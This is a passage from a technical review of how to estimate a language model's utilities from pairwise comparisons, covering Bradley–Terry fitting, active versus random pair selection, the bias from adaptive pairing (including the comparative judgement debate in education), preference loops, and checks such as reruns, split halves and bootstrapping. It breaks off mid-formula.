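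On such lists, assuming a choice model can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. When answers are fully consistent, sorting finds the best item in about N log N comparisons, while Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needs about N² log N because it keeps choosing opponents at random. In the same paper's simulations with ten items, two algorithms designed for Bradley–Terry-like choices found the best item with fewer comparisons than Heckel and colleagues' algorithm only when the strongest preferences were close to certain.

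Those two algorithms were also fragile. When Heckel and colleagues replaced a growing share of the Bradley–Terry probabilities with random ones, both soon needed many more comparisons and often picked the wrong item. The algorithm that only counted wins against random opponents kept working. These tests searched for a single winner among ten items, so the failure rates don't carry over to a fitted scale of 500 outcomes. But they do show that an algorithm that saves comparisons by assuming a choice model can fail when that model is wrong.

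### Using item features to choose pairs

*Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues, 2024) tested active selection using descriptions of the items. Its basic model represents each item by a list of numerical features and assumes that the item's utility is a weighted sum of them. Comparing two items therefore also improves the estimates for similar items, including some that nobody has compared yet.

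GURO scores each pair by multiplying p(1 − p) by the standard error of the utility gap, where p is the predicted choice probability, and picks the pair with the highest score. The score is approximately the standard deviation of p. The D criterion uses the variance of the gap instead of its standard error, so GURO favours pairs with close utilities more strongly. For example, suppose one pair has a gap of 0 with a standard error of 0.5, and another has a gap of 2 with a standard error of 1. GURO scores them 0.125 and 0.105 and picks the first, while the D criterion scores them 0.063 and 0.105 and picks the second.

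In the first experiment, Bergström and colleagues ordered 200 chest X-rays by the patient's age, using 35 features and simulated responses that followed their model exactly. Across 100 runs of 2,000 comparisons each, GURO and a Bayesian version of it had lower average ordering errors than the other methods, including random sampling. BALD, a rule based on expected information gain, did about as well as GURO at first but then stopped improving. Bergström and colleagues say this is because BALD avoids pairs with noisy answers, which are often the hardest to order.

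They then used three sets of human judgements, keeping 10 per cent of each for testing.

| Items | Number of items | Features | Human comparisons | Share of all pairs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted versions of an image | 100 | 63 | 27,730 | 100% |
| Political advertisements | 935 | 162 | 9,528 | 2.2% |
| Photographs of faces | 6,072 | 75 | 110,349 | 0.6% |

GURO matched or beat the alternatives in every experiment, but the choice of pairs made only a modest difference for the distorted images. For the advertisements and faces, the utility model mattered a great deal. Models that used only features improved quickly and then levelled off, because the features couldn't explain the finer differences. TrueSkill, a rating system that ignores features, improved slowly but steadily. A hybrid that added a separate adjustment for each item improved quickly and kept improving, and it helped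 both random sampling and the active rules.

Some active rules did worse than random sampling. With the features-only model, BALD levelled off at a higher error than random sampling did. In a separate synthetic test, picking the pair with the largest standard error, without accounting for how noisy the answer would be, was significantly worse than random sampling on some problems.

The human data probably understate what active selection can do. The rules could select only pairs that people had already compared, which the original researchers had chosen at random. Because only 2.2 per cent of the pairs were available, a rule often couldn't select the pair it ranked highest. Bergström and colleagues acknowledge that this made the methods choose unusually similar comparisons.

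Preference studies could use the hybrid model, since outcomes are texts that a language model can turn into features. Gilg found that a model's internal activations predict its utilities with a correlation of 0.86, which suggests that such features would be informative. They could also help a selection rule choose sensible pairs when there are still few responses. The final fit should keep a separate adjustment for each outcome, because otherwise it could miss preferences that the features don't explain.

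### When preferences drift or the choice model is wrong

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared random questions with BALD and with a rule that picks the comparison closest to even, much like Mazeika and colleagues' gap filter. They simulated people who choose between cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each case had 3 to 15 features, and most of the simulated people valued a case by a weighted sum of them. Keswani and colleagues fitted the weights to each simulated person's answers to 5 to 50 questions, then predicted the answers to 1,000 new comparisons. They averaged the results over 50 simulated people per setting.

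When preferences changed partway through a run, the active rules still relied on questions they had chosen under the old preferences. With five features and an early change, BALD usually overtook random sampling again within 10 to 20 questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active rules often did no better than random sampling for the rest of the run, and sometimes did worse.

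Active selection also had less of an advantage when the choice model was wrong. Some simulated people chose using a small decision tree, for example giving priority to patients above a certain age, while the program fitted a weighted sum. In that case, BALD did slightly better than random sampling when there were many features, but both active rules did about the same as random sampling or worse when there were few. If people's preferences included only a few interactions between features, active selection still beat random sampling after 30 questions. Its lead shrank as more of the relevant features were missing from the program's data.

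In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, the effect of noise on active selection depended on where the noise entered. When they added it after the simulated person had valued both cases, BALD still beat random sampling, even at high noise levels. Errors of this kind are most common in close pairs, as the standard choice models assume. When they instead redrew the person's feature weights for every question, effectively giving the person a different set of preferences each time, active selection helped only if the weights varied little.

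### Which of these conditions hold for language models

Drift should rarely be a problem, because researchers can ask every question in a fresh prompt, and if the model's weights are fixed, its earlier answers can't affect later ones. Even within a long context, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's utilities for seven sampled outcomes barely changed as they revealed more of a software engineering log. Drift could still occur if researchers put many questions in one conversation or if the provider updates the model during data collection.

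Ordinary sampling noise is common, but BALD handled it well. Noise from shifting preferences is more worrying. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model in which each response comes from one of several complete orderings, which is close to redrawing the weights for every question. In 8 of their 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put essentially all the mixture weight on one ordering. In others, the effective number of orderings was nearly five. The number also varied by task for the same model. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes.

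A model that mixes different preference orderings can mislead a selection rule that looks for close pairs. Suppose the model uses two orderings equally often, and x is far above y in one but far below it in the other. Its responses will split evenly between x and y, so a Bradley–Terry fit will treat them as close. The rule may then compare x with other outcomes near y, although x isn't close to them in either ordering. Random sampling doesn't favor such conflicts, but nobody has measured how much they reduce the advantage of active selection.

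Forced choices can hide indecision in a similar way. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people with several competing priorities and learned their preferences by Bayesian active learning. When the simulated people resolved their indecision arbitrarily or by a fixed bias, the learner lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and a little on others. Letting them report that they were undecided made learning considerably faster. When a language model answers A in both orders, we can't tell from the averaged result whether it is indifferent or undecided between two strong considerations.

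Small deviations that affect each pair independently seem less harmful. In the earlier quirk model, with τ = 0.5 and the same 20-unit list, random sampling would still need nearly four times as many pairs to match the precision of sampling within 2 units. Larger and more systematic deviations could remove that advantage. But the evidence for several orderings comes from fairly small models, and loops were rare in the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested. Active selection is therefore more likely to beat random sampling for strong models with widely spread utilities than for small models whose choices fit a single scale poorly.

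## How can the choice of pairs bias the fitted utilities?

If we ran the same study a thousand times with fresh responses, the fitted utility of a kayak would vary a little from run to run. This variation is noise, and a standard error measures its typical size. If the average of the thousand fitted values were above or below the kayak's true utility, the difference would be bias. Collecting more responses reduces noise but may not reduce bias. Rerunning the study doesn't reveal bias either, because the runs would still produce similar utilities if every run stretched the whole scale by 50%.

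When a model's choices don't follow a single scale, there are no true utilities to compare the fitted utilities with. A sensible benchmark is then the fit researchers would get if they collected the same number of responses for every pair.

### Few responses stretch the scale

Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 75 per cent of the time, which is a utility gap of 1.10 under Bradley–Terry. In 20 responses the horse would win 15 on average, but by chance it might win 18 or 12. Eighteen wins give a fitted gap of 2.20, 1.10 too high, while twelve give 0.41, 0.69 too low. The log-odds rise faster as the share approaches 100 per cent, so three extra wins raise the fitted gap by more than three fewer wins lower it. The fitted gap averages 1.17 over all results except 20 out of 20, which would make it infinite.

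A bias of 0.07 hardly matters when the standard error is 0.52. The bias also shrinks faster than the standard error as responses accumulate, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of responses rather than to its square root. For 500 outcomes spread evenly over 20 units, with random partners and 720 responses per outcome, a rough calculation puts the top outcome's utility a few hundredths of a unit too high, with a standard error of 0.24. With 30 responses per outcome, the same calculation makes the bias 24 times as large but the standard error only five times as large.

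Putting a limit on the utilities can reverse the direction of the bias. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (Wang, Shah and Ravi, 2019) analyses the version of maximum likelihood that much of the theory uses, which keeps every fitted utility between −B and B. If an outcome's true utility is exactly B, chance can push its estimate down but never up, so the estimate is too low on average. The same limit makes the estimates for the worst outcomes too high. The paper's simulation had 25 items with utilities from −1 to 1 and five responses to every pair. Over 5,000 runs, the fit underrated the top items and overrated the bottom ones.

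Wang and colleagues prove that the worst bias from clipping is at least of order 1/√R, where R is the number of responses per item. Noise shrinks at the same rate, so collecting more responses never makes the bias negligible relative to the noise. They reduce the bias by setting the limit wider than the true range of utilities. Any fixed margin brings the bias down to order 1/R, apart from logarithmic factors, and the squared error still shrinks at the best possible rate. They prove this only for studies that compare every pair, but in simulations the wider limit also reduced bias on sparse random graphs. Researchers rarely know the true range, so they should err towards a wider limit.

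Penalties also reduce exaggerated gaps, but too strong a penalty shrinks real differences. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, recommend David Firth's correction for studies with randomly chosen pairs. It adds imaginary responses to each compared pair and splits them evenly between the two outcomes. The number added is the pair's leverage, which equals its weight times its effective resistance. A pair that is the only link between two outcomes has a leverage of 1, so each outcome gets half a win. In the horse and kayak example, this reduces the average fitted gap to 1.10, almost exactly the true value. Leverages add up to N − 1 over all compared pairs, so a study with 500 outcomes and 180,000 real responses gains only 499 imaginary ones.

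### Adaptive choice keeps early luck alive

Suppose every outcome on a list has the same true utility. Researchers compare each outcome 20 times with one reference outcome, whose utility they set to zero. The model happens to choose a bicycle over the reference in 12 of the 20 responses, so the bicycle's fitted utility is 0.41.

The researchers then compare the bicycle 20 times with a second partner. If they pick the partner at random, its estimate is zero on average. The new responses split about evenly, and the bicycle's estimate falls to about 0.27. But if a selection rule picks a partner whose estimate is also 0.41, chance has inflated that estimate as much as the bicycle's. The responses again split about evenly, which is what two outcomes at 0.41 should produce, so both estimates stay where they are and the early error isn't corrected.

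Matching partners also makes the reported standard errors too small. Let v be the variance of an estimate after the comparison with the reference. After the second comparison, the variance is 2v/3 with random partners and 10v/9 with matched ones. The usual formula gives 2v/3 in both cases because the graph has the same shape. With matched partners, the true standard errors are therefore 29 per cent larger than those the formula gives.

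This matters for the statistic that assessment researchers use to judge such scales, called scale separation reliability:

reliability = (V − E) / V

Here V is the variance of the fitted utilities across the list and E is their average squared standard error. The outcomes in the example don't differ, so the reliability should be zero. It is zero with random partners, but 0.40 with matched partners after a single round of selection.

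The fitting procedure doesn't correct for this. As Hamilton and Tawn show, the chance that a rule picks a given pair depends only on the responses already collected, so it drops out when the software maximises the likelihood. The same responses therefore give the same utilities whichever rule chose the pairs. But an adaptive rule makes responses that produce extreme utilities more likely.

### The dispute over adaptive comparative judgement

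Researchers in education argued about this problem for years before anyone fitted utilities to a language model. Between 2004 and 2010, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed adaptive comparative judgement, in which software chooses which pieces of student work each judge compares. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the first full trial of the method, in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. Their 3,416 judgements covered less than 6 per cent of the possible pairs.

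Alastair Pollitt, who helped develop the method, argued that it was efficient. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then A would almost certainly beat D, so he thought asking a judge to compare them wasted time. Computerised tests that adapt to each candidate had cut the number of questions by half or more, and Pollitt expected similar savings. The software began with four Swiss rounds. It then looked for pairs of portfolios about 0.67 apart in utility, so that the better one should win two times in three. Such a pair still gives 90 per cent of the information that an evenly matched pair would, and the judges found the choice manageable.

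Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment tested adaptive comparative judgment by simulation in 2015. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability statistic, even raising it above 0.8 when the data are random. A reliability of 0.8 would normally suggest that most of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality. Pollitt replied that the simulations didn't resemble real judging.

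Bramley and Vitello then collected real judgements on 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at 16. One group of examiners judged pairs picked by an adaptive rule, and another judged random pairs. The reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive scores and 0.72 for the random ones. Judges had also compared nearly every pair among 20 of the essays, which let Bramley and Vitello measure how far the adaptive scale had stretched. Correcting for this lowered the adaptive reliability to 0.84, still above 0.72. The efficiency gain may therefore have been real, but the random scores agreed slightly better with outside measures.

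Hamilton and Tawn refitted the same data with several penalties. The table gives the standard deviation of the essays' fitted utilities.

| Fitting method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All judgements together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | not finite | 1.52 |
| Firth's correction | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Win totals moved up to 0.3 away from 0 and 100 per cent | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
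| A quarter of a win and a loss against an imaginary average essay | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 of a win and a loss, shared among all other essays | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 of a win and a loss, shared among all other essays | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a penalty, the adaptive scale was three times as wide as the scale from all the judgements. If judges would prefer one essay to another 82% of the time, a scale stretched that much would predict 99%. A shortage of data can't be the main reason for the stretching, because the adaptive study had slightly more judgements per essay (14.4) than the random one (13.3).

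The method in the third row is the default in a widely used software package. It fails because it corrects an essay's win total in proportion to how far its share of wins is from half. Under adaptive pairing, strong essays meet strong opponents and win about half the time, so they get almost no correction. The methods in the last two rows work better because they add a little evidence to every possible pair, so the correction grows whenever the fit puts an essay far from the rest of the list, whatever its share of wins.

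No single penalty suits every study, though. A setting of 0.5 brought the scale from adaptive pairs close to the right width but shrank the scale from random pairs too much. In Hamilton and Tawn's simulations, with 100 items and 20 comparisons each, a setting of 0.3 was enough for Swiss pairing. They suspect that the pairing rule in the essay study needed a higher setting because it matched essays more closely.

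Their preferred remedy is a bootstrap, which repeats the whole study on simulated responses:

1. Fit the utilities to the real responses.
2. Treat those utilities as true and simulate the study again, keeping only the initial random pairs and letting the selection rule choose the rest.
3. Fit the simulated responses, and repeat the simulation many times (they used 40).
4. Subtract from each original utility the average amount by which the simulated fits overshot it.

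In simulations, this correction removed nearly all the bias, whichever penalty it started from, and also produced confidence intervals. It requires the exact selection rule, so it couldn't be applied to the essays. Researchers who study language models have that rule as a program, and they can run it on simulated responses without querying the model.

In response to the criticism, Kimbell reports, the company behind the software built a fix into a modified algorithm. According to Hamilton and Tawn, the fix made pairing less adaptive, and another large provider, No More Marking, stopped work on its own adaptive scheme. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022), however, finds that the reliability statistic can be useful even when the fitted scale is too wide, but that estimating the spread accurately takes many comparisons. It tentatively recommends 41 comparisons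 per item, more than the 26 to 37 that the earlier meta-analysis associated with a reliability of 0.90.

In a study like Mazeika and colleagues', with about 720 responses per outcome, the overall stretching should be far milder than in the essay study. Early luck is small compared with the difference in utility between a kayak and an asteroid impact. But the standard errors could still be too small for comparing outcomes with similar utilities, because in the worked example the ratio of real to calculated error doesn't depend on the number of responses. Gilg's study of 10,000 tasks, with as few as 30 responses per task, is closer to the school studies. Its reported precision is more trustworthy than a reliability statistic would be, because it comes from reruns. Early luck doesn't carry over from one run to the next, so feedback within a run can't inflate the correlation between runs.

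Mixing in random pairs is the simplest protection. When Hamilton and Tawn fitted all the essay judgements together, the scale had nearly the same width under every method. The combined data also had more judgements per essay, which may explain part of this agreement.

### A loop has no single answer

Even unlimited responses can't remove bias if the choice model is wrong. Suppose a language model chooses the horse over the kayak 75 per cent of the time, the kayak over a bicycle 75 per cent of the time, and the bicycle over the horse 60 per cent of the time. These preferences form a loop, so no set of utilities reproduces them. The next table shows the utilities Bradley–Terry fits to these exact percentages, with the bicycle's utility set to zero.

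| Pairs asked about | Horse | Kayak | Bicycle | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse–kayak and kayak–bicycle | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0 | Horse, kayak, bicycle |
| Horse–kayak and horse–bicycle | −0.41 | −1.51 | 0 | Bicycle, horse, kayak |
| Kayak–bicycle and horse–bicycle | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0 | Kayak, bicycle, horse |
| All three equally often | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | Horse, kayak, bicycle |
| All three, with horse–bicycle ten times as often | −0.29 | −0.14 | 0 | Bicycle, kayak, horse |

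Any of the three outcomes can rank first, depending on which pair the researchers leave out. Even if they ask about all three pairs, changing the number of responses per pair alone can reverse the order.

Each two-pair design fits its own data perfectly, so the researchers would see no sign of a problem. Active selection can make this worse. After the design in the top row, the fitted utilities of the horse and the bicycle are 2.20 apart, so a rule that favours close pairs would skip the one comparison that contradicts the fit.

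Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit minimises

Σ q(x, y) · KL( p(x, y) ‖ p̂(x, y) )

where q is the share of responses that went to the pair, p is the model's real choice probability and p̂ is the probability that the fitted utilities predict. If some set of utilities matches every p, the fit finds it whatever q is, as long as the graph is connected. Otherwise the fit is a compromise that favours the pairs with the most responses, and a different q gives a different compromise.

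This convergence was tested on synthetic data with 16 items. One set of choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the other violated it but had the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached those best-fitting scores in both cases. Their typical error fell from 0.24 to 0.10 for the choices that followed the model and from 0.25 to 0.07 for those that didn't. The error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was right, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was wrong. So when the model was wrong, more data made the scores repeatable but did not make their predictions accurate. Because the experiment kept the mix of pairs fixed, it confirms that the scores converge even when the model is wrong, but it doesn't show how far they would shift if the mix changed.

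A second experiment gives a rough idea of how much the mix of pairs can matter. Pukdee and colleagues fitted scores to 10,000 comparisons from each of four collections of real preference data, then tested all four fits on one collection, UltraFeedback. The fit to UltraFeedback's own comparisons predicted 82 per cent of the test choices, while the fits to two safety-focused collections predicted 74 and 75 per cent. The collections differ in more than their choice of pairs, but the result supports the advice to collect comparisons similar to those the scores will be used to predict.

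### How a few random answers change the scale

The choice model can also be wrong in ways that produce no loops. Language models sometimes refuse to choose, or state that they are picking at random. Chawla and colleagues allow for this by assuming that some fraction α of responses are coin tosses:

P(x over y) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−[u(x) − u(y)])

Take α = 0.05 and 500 outcomes spread evenly over 20 units. However far apart two outcomes are, the worse one now wins 2.5 per cent of the time. Ordinary Bradley–Terry allows that only if the gap is about 3.7. If researchers fit it to random pairs, many of which are 5 or 10 units apart, these upsets squeeze the fitted scale to between 10 and 11 units. If they use only pairs within 2 units of each other, where upsets are common anyway, the scale comes out at nearly 19 units. (Both figures assume that the fit shrinks the scale evenly.)

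In this case, active selection comes closer to the true scale. But the random design predicts choices between distant outcomes better, because its utilities were fitted to such choices. The two designs could therefore give estimates that differ by almost a factor of two for how much more the same language model values one outcome than another, even without noise. Adding α to the fitted model would remove most of the difference.

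### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues provide the best evidence that a single scale is often wrong for language models. They asked about every pair, so the inconsistencies they found can't come from the choice of pairs. They also repeated their test separately for each wording and order of presentation, and the single-scale assumption still failed.

They tested their mixture of up to five orderings by hiding all the responses to a fifth of the pairs, fitting the mixture to the rest and predicting the hidden responses. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale. Its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and on a factual task about the half-lives of isotopes, and it had little or no advantage on jokes and city populations.

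The extra orderings can also appear on factual questions, so they don't always reflect competing values. When Chawla and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 14B which of two American cities has more people, orderings with a combined weight of 41 per cent put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the dominant ordering put it 41st. Its real position among US cities is 19th. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8 per cent broke the rule for a single scale, compared with 5.7 per cent of all triples.

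The choice of partners can determine a fitted utility, as in Denver's case. Suppose for simplicity that the remaining 59 per cent of responses all come from the ordering that puts Denver 41st, and that the other cities keep their places. Denver then wins about 41 per cent of its comparisons with any city between 4th and 40th place. If a study compared it only with cities near the top, its fitted utility would be 0.36 below theirs, which would place it close to the top of the list. If the study used only cities around 35th place, Denver would be 0.36 below those instead. Under a rule that selects close pairs, the results would support whichever position Denver started from, because a win rate of about 41 per cent always suggests a near neighbour.

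The number of orderings is uncertain because errors that are correlated across pairs could produce similar patterns, and Chawla and colleagues have no independent evidence that the orderings correspond to anything inside the models. On synthetic data, their method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. The method would also be hard to use when only a small share of the pairs is compared, because five orderings of 500 outcomes have about 2,500 free parameters, more than a quarter of the number of pairs in the study by Mazeika and colleagues.

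### When a connected graph isn't enough

Even if a model has a single consistent ranking, comparisons on a connected graph may not be enough to recover it. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, dropped the S-shaped formula. They assumed only that the outcomes have an order, and that the preference for a better outcome never weakens as its opponent gets worse. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity, and it is the rule that Chawla and colleagues tested. Unlimited responses on any connected graph determine every choice probability under Bradley–Terry or a Thurstonian model with equal variances, but often not under this weaker assumption.

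Suppose a star graph compares one central outcome with each of 499 others. If the model prefers the central outcome to all the others and always chooses the outcome it prefers, it will choose the central one every time, regardless of how it ranks the other 499. Two models that share this favourite but have opposite preferences on the remaining 124,251 of the 124,750 possible pairs would therefore give identical data.

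Asking about many more pairs doesn't necessarily help. Suppose researchers split the list in half and compare each outcome with all 250 in the other half, which covers 62,500 pairs. If every outcome in one half is better than every outcome in the other, and the better outcome wins 90 per cent of the time however far apart the two are, the responses contain no information about the order within each half. Bradley–Terry would still return finite utilities, but they would be equal for all 250 outcomes in each half. Pananjady and colleagues reach similar conclusions for paths and for two clusters with only a few pairs between them.

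Their remedy is to assign the outcomes to positions in the graph at random. The average squared error in the choice probabilities is then at most of order 1/√d, where d is the number of partners per outcome. Halving this limit takes four times as many partners, and repeating the same questions can't generally get around it. Links between groups matter less than under Bradley–Terry. Two groups with no pair between them can still work if both are large and random, because each is then a representative sample of the whole list. Groups based on categories, such as gifts and disasters, aren't representative, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them.

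These results apply to pairs that researchers fix in advance, so they understate how well a good active rule can do. Such a rule compares outcomes that are next to each other in the ranking, which reveals their order directly. But ranking outcomes by their share of wins, as Pananjady and colleagues do, works poorly with these pairs, because every outcome faces close opponents and wins about half of its comparisons.

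Reserving part of the budget for random pairs helps with all these kinds of misfit. If researchers know the probability with which they drew each pair, they can also weight its responses by the inverse of that probability, which brings the fit closer to the one they would get from comparing every pair. Weighting can't correct for pairs that a filter always excludes. No choice of pairs can recover a preference that has no effect on pairwise answers, and Flanigan and Si prove that people can have such preferences. For example, someone who wants a decision rule to spread harm fairly across groups can't express that in answers about one case at a time.

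### Pseudolabels feed predictions back as data

The optional last phase of Mazeika and colleagues' procedure adds the utility model's confident predictions to the data, so any bias already in the fit is counted as evidence. In the loop example, a utility model fitted to the horse–kayak and kayak–bicycle comparisons predicts that the horse beats the bicycle 90 per cent of the time. With a confidence threshold slightly below 90 per cent, the procedure would record a win for the horse, although the language model prefers the bicycle.

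Rounding each prediction up to a certain win can also distort a correct scale. In the earlier example, 500 outcomes are spread evenly over 20 units, and there are about 90,000 pseudolabels. Suppose the two outcomes in each of the 9,000 real pairs are within 2 units of each other. Assuming that the scale stretches evenly, it grows by about 5 per cent if each pseudolabel counts as one response, and by about a third, to nearly 27 units, if each counts as 20, like a real pair.

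Keeping the exact probabilities avoids the stretching, but the software would calculate standard errors as though it had real data on 99,000 pairs. If each pseudolabel counts as 20 responses, the apparent information about the length of the scale is between five and six times the real amount, so the standard error of that length is less than half as large as it should be. Researchers who use pseudolabels for another purpose should therefore calculate both utilities and standard errors from the real responses alone.

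## How can a study check that its utilities do not depend on the sampled pairs?

If a study samples 7 per cent of the pairs among 500 outcomes and ranks a horse above a kayak, a different 7 per cent might have reversed them. In that case, their published order depends partly on which pairs the researchers sampled. Researchers can test for this by collecting new pairs, refitting parts of the existing data, or predicting pairs they kept out of the fit. Comparing samples can't reveal an error that affects every sample equally, so a study needs more than one kind of check.

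### Running the selection again

The most direct check is to repeat the whole procedure with a new random start. Sampling noise, quirks of individual pairs and chance results early in a run differ between runs, so they lower the correlation between the two sets of utilities. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a correlation of 0.94 from reruns of this kind.

A new seed doesn't guarantee new pairs. On the list of 500 outcomes spread evenly over 20 units, about 23,700 pairs lie within 2 units of each other. If a rule draws 9,000 pairs from these, two runs will share about 3,400, and any quirks in the shared pairs will shift both runs' utilities in the same direction. Researchers can avoid this by excluding the first run's pairs from the second. With 10,000 tasks, the overlap should be only a few per cent.

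Two runs can also differ in important ways despite a high correlation. With 36 random partners per outcome and 20 responses per pair, two runs on this list would correlate at about 0.999, yet about three of the top ten outcomes in one run would be missing from the top ten in the other. The correlation could still be 1 if one run's scale were twice as wide as the other's. It therefore helps to report the slope of one set of utilities against the other, and how many of the top and bottom outcomes appear in both runs.

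Many studies change how the question is asked instead of changing the pairs. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, syntax, framing, option labels and surrounding context, and found high correlations throughout, but they report no run that changes only the pairs. Gilg and colleagues measured the utilities of 200 tasks again after adding the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the new utilities correlated at 0.975 with the old ones. Those tasks were probably also paired with different tasks in the shorter list, so the result is indirect evidence that the choice of pairs mattered little.

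Reruns can't show whether the choice model is right, because a rule that favours close pairs may skip the same contradictory comparison in every run.

### Splitting the pairs into two halves

A cheaper check divides the pairs at random into two sets, fits each separately and correlates the results. As *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) explains, this correlation r is not yet the reliability of the whole, because each half contains only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula makes the adjustment:

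reliability of the full data = 2r / (1 + r)

A single split can give a misleading correlation by chance, so researchers usually repeat the split. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split a sample of human respondents 1,000 times. For one quantity related to ideology, the halves correlated at only 0.35. The formula raises this to 0.52, and the square root of that, 0.72, is the highest expected correlation between a noise-free prediction and the full sample. Both the formula and the square root are approximate for rank correlations.

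The split must divide the pairs, not the responses to each pair. In the earlier example with 36 partners, 20 responses per pair and quirks of size τ = 0.5, a utility gap has a standard error of 0.16. If each half had ten responses to every pair, the two fits would share all the quirks, and the standard error estimated from their agreement would be only 0.11.

Each half also has to be connected and give a finite fit. With 10,000 tasks, 30 partners per task and one response per pair, each half would have an average of about 15 partners per task. Even if every answer were a coin toss, about four tasks in each half would have won or lost every comparison. The penalty would determine those tasks' utilities, and using the same penalty in both halves can make the halves agree.

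Active selection also makes the two halves agree more than two separate runs would. Suppose chance variation in responses that later fall into half A makes the bicycle look better than it is. The rule then pairs it with outcomes that look equally good, some of them only because of chance variation in half B. When researchers fit half B, the comparisons with those outcomes raise the bicycle's utility there too. A better plan is to run the selection twice from the start, each time with half the budget, compare the results and then pool all the responses for the final fit.

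### Estimating the error from one run

Bootstrapping estimates the error in the fitted utility gaps without new responses. Researchers draw as many pairs as the study has, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. Each time they draw a pair, they include all its responses. They refit the utilities to this sample, repeat the process a few hundred times, and use the standard deviation of each gap across the refits as its standard error.

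Resampling responses within each pair would again leave the graph of compared pairs, including its quirks, unchanged. At temperature 0 it would also add noise that the model's responses don't have. If a model answers "A" in both orders, the result is 1–1 every time, but drawing two responses with replacement gives 2–0 or 0–2 half the time.

A resample contains about 63 per cent of the distinct pairs, which can disconnect outcomes with few partners. For example, an outcome with two partners loses both in about 14 per cent of resamples. A study can avoid this by keeping every pair in the fit and giving each one a random positive weight with a mean of 1.

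Researchers can also resample the outcomes and keep only the pairs in which both outcomes were drawn, about 40 per cent of the total. This shows how much a summary of the whole list depends on which outcomes are in it, but not whether a given outcome would keep its utility if it were compared with different outcomes.

The inverse of the graph Laplacian gives standard errors in one step and is the quickest way to find bottlenecks and badly placed outcomes. It assumes that the choice model is right and that the researchers fixed the pairs in advance. Comparing its standard errors with the differences between runs on different pairs tests these assumptions. Suppose the formula gives a standard error of 0.107, but the same utility gaps typically differ by 0.23 between two runs. The actual standard error of each run is then 0.23/√2 ≈ 0.16. For evenly matched pairs with 20 responses each, pair-specific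 quirks of size τ = 0.5 would explain the excess. Luck in the early responses would also explain it, but simulating the selection rule could help rule that out.

Resampling the pairs would detect quirks that are independent from pair to pair, but it would miss some of the effect of chance in the early comparisons because it doesn't rerun the selection. Neither resampling nor rerunning the selection can show how the utilities would change if the study included pairs that the selection rule always excludes.

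### Thinning a complete data set

If a study has asked about every pair, researchers can delete most of the data, refit the utilities, and see how many comparisons they need before the utilities stop changing much. Autenrieth's 144 scenarios would suit this test. Researchers could keep 18 partners per scenario, then 36, then 72, drawing many random graphs at each size, and plot how much the fitted gaps between utilities differ from those fitted to the complete data.

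This curve makes sparse designs look better than they are, because the thinned data are part of the complete data. If the scenarios were spread over 20 Bradley–Terry units, fits with 72 partners per scenario would typically differ from the complete fit by 0.17, even though their standard error would be 0.24. At 143 partners, the thinned data are the complete data, so the difference is zero however noisy the responses are. Comparing two thinned sets that share no pairs removes this effect.

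Thinning can also expose a biased selection rule, which reruns can't. A program can hide the answers, let the rule choose which pairs to reveal, and compare the resulting utilities with those fitted to all pairs. Chawla and colleagues' data would be a demanding test, because a single scale failed in nearly all of their combinations of model and task.

A study with 500 outcomes can do something similar on a small part of its list by asking about every pair among 60 randomly chosen outcomes. That makes 1,770 pairs, or 3,540 responses with one in each order, about 2 per cent of what Mazeika and colleagues collected per model. The difference between the sparse fit and the complete fit in how they space those 60 outcomes measures how much the sampling of pairs has distorted the scale.

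### Refitting without the actively chosen pairs

Researchers who record how they chose each pair can fit the random pairs alone and compare the result with the full fit, as Hamilton and Tawn did for the school essays. They can also remove one category of comparison partners and refit. When Gilg and colleagues refitted without the general instructions, the remaining utilities changed fairly little, but the direction in the model's activations that best predicted them turned by about 45 degrees (a cosine of 0.705). Training on fewer tasks may explain some of that turn, but the result suggests that later analyses can be more sensitive to the choice of partners than the utilities are.

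Mazeika and colleagues' default design has too few random pairs for a separate fit, because it starts with only two random partners per outcome. A study can instead keep the full fit and ask whether it predicts random pairs with the right confidence. For each random pair with a fitted gap g, the predicted probability becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·g))

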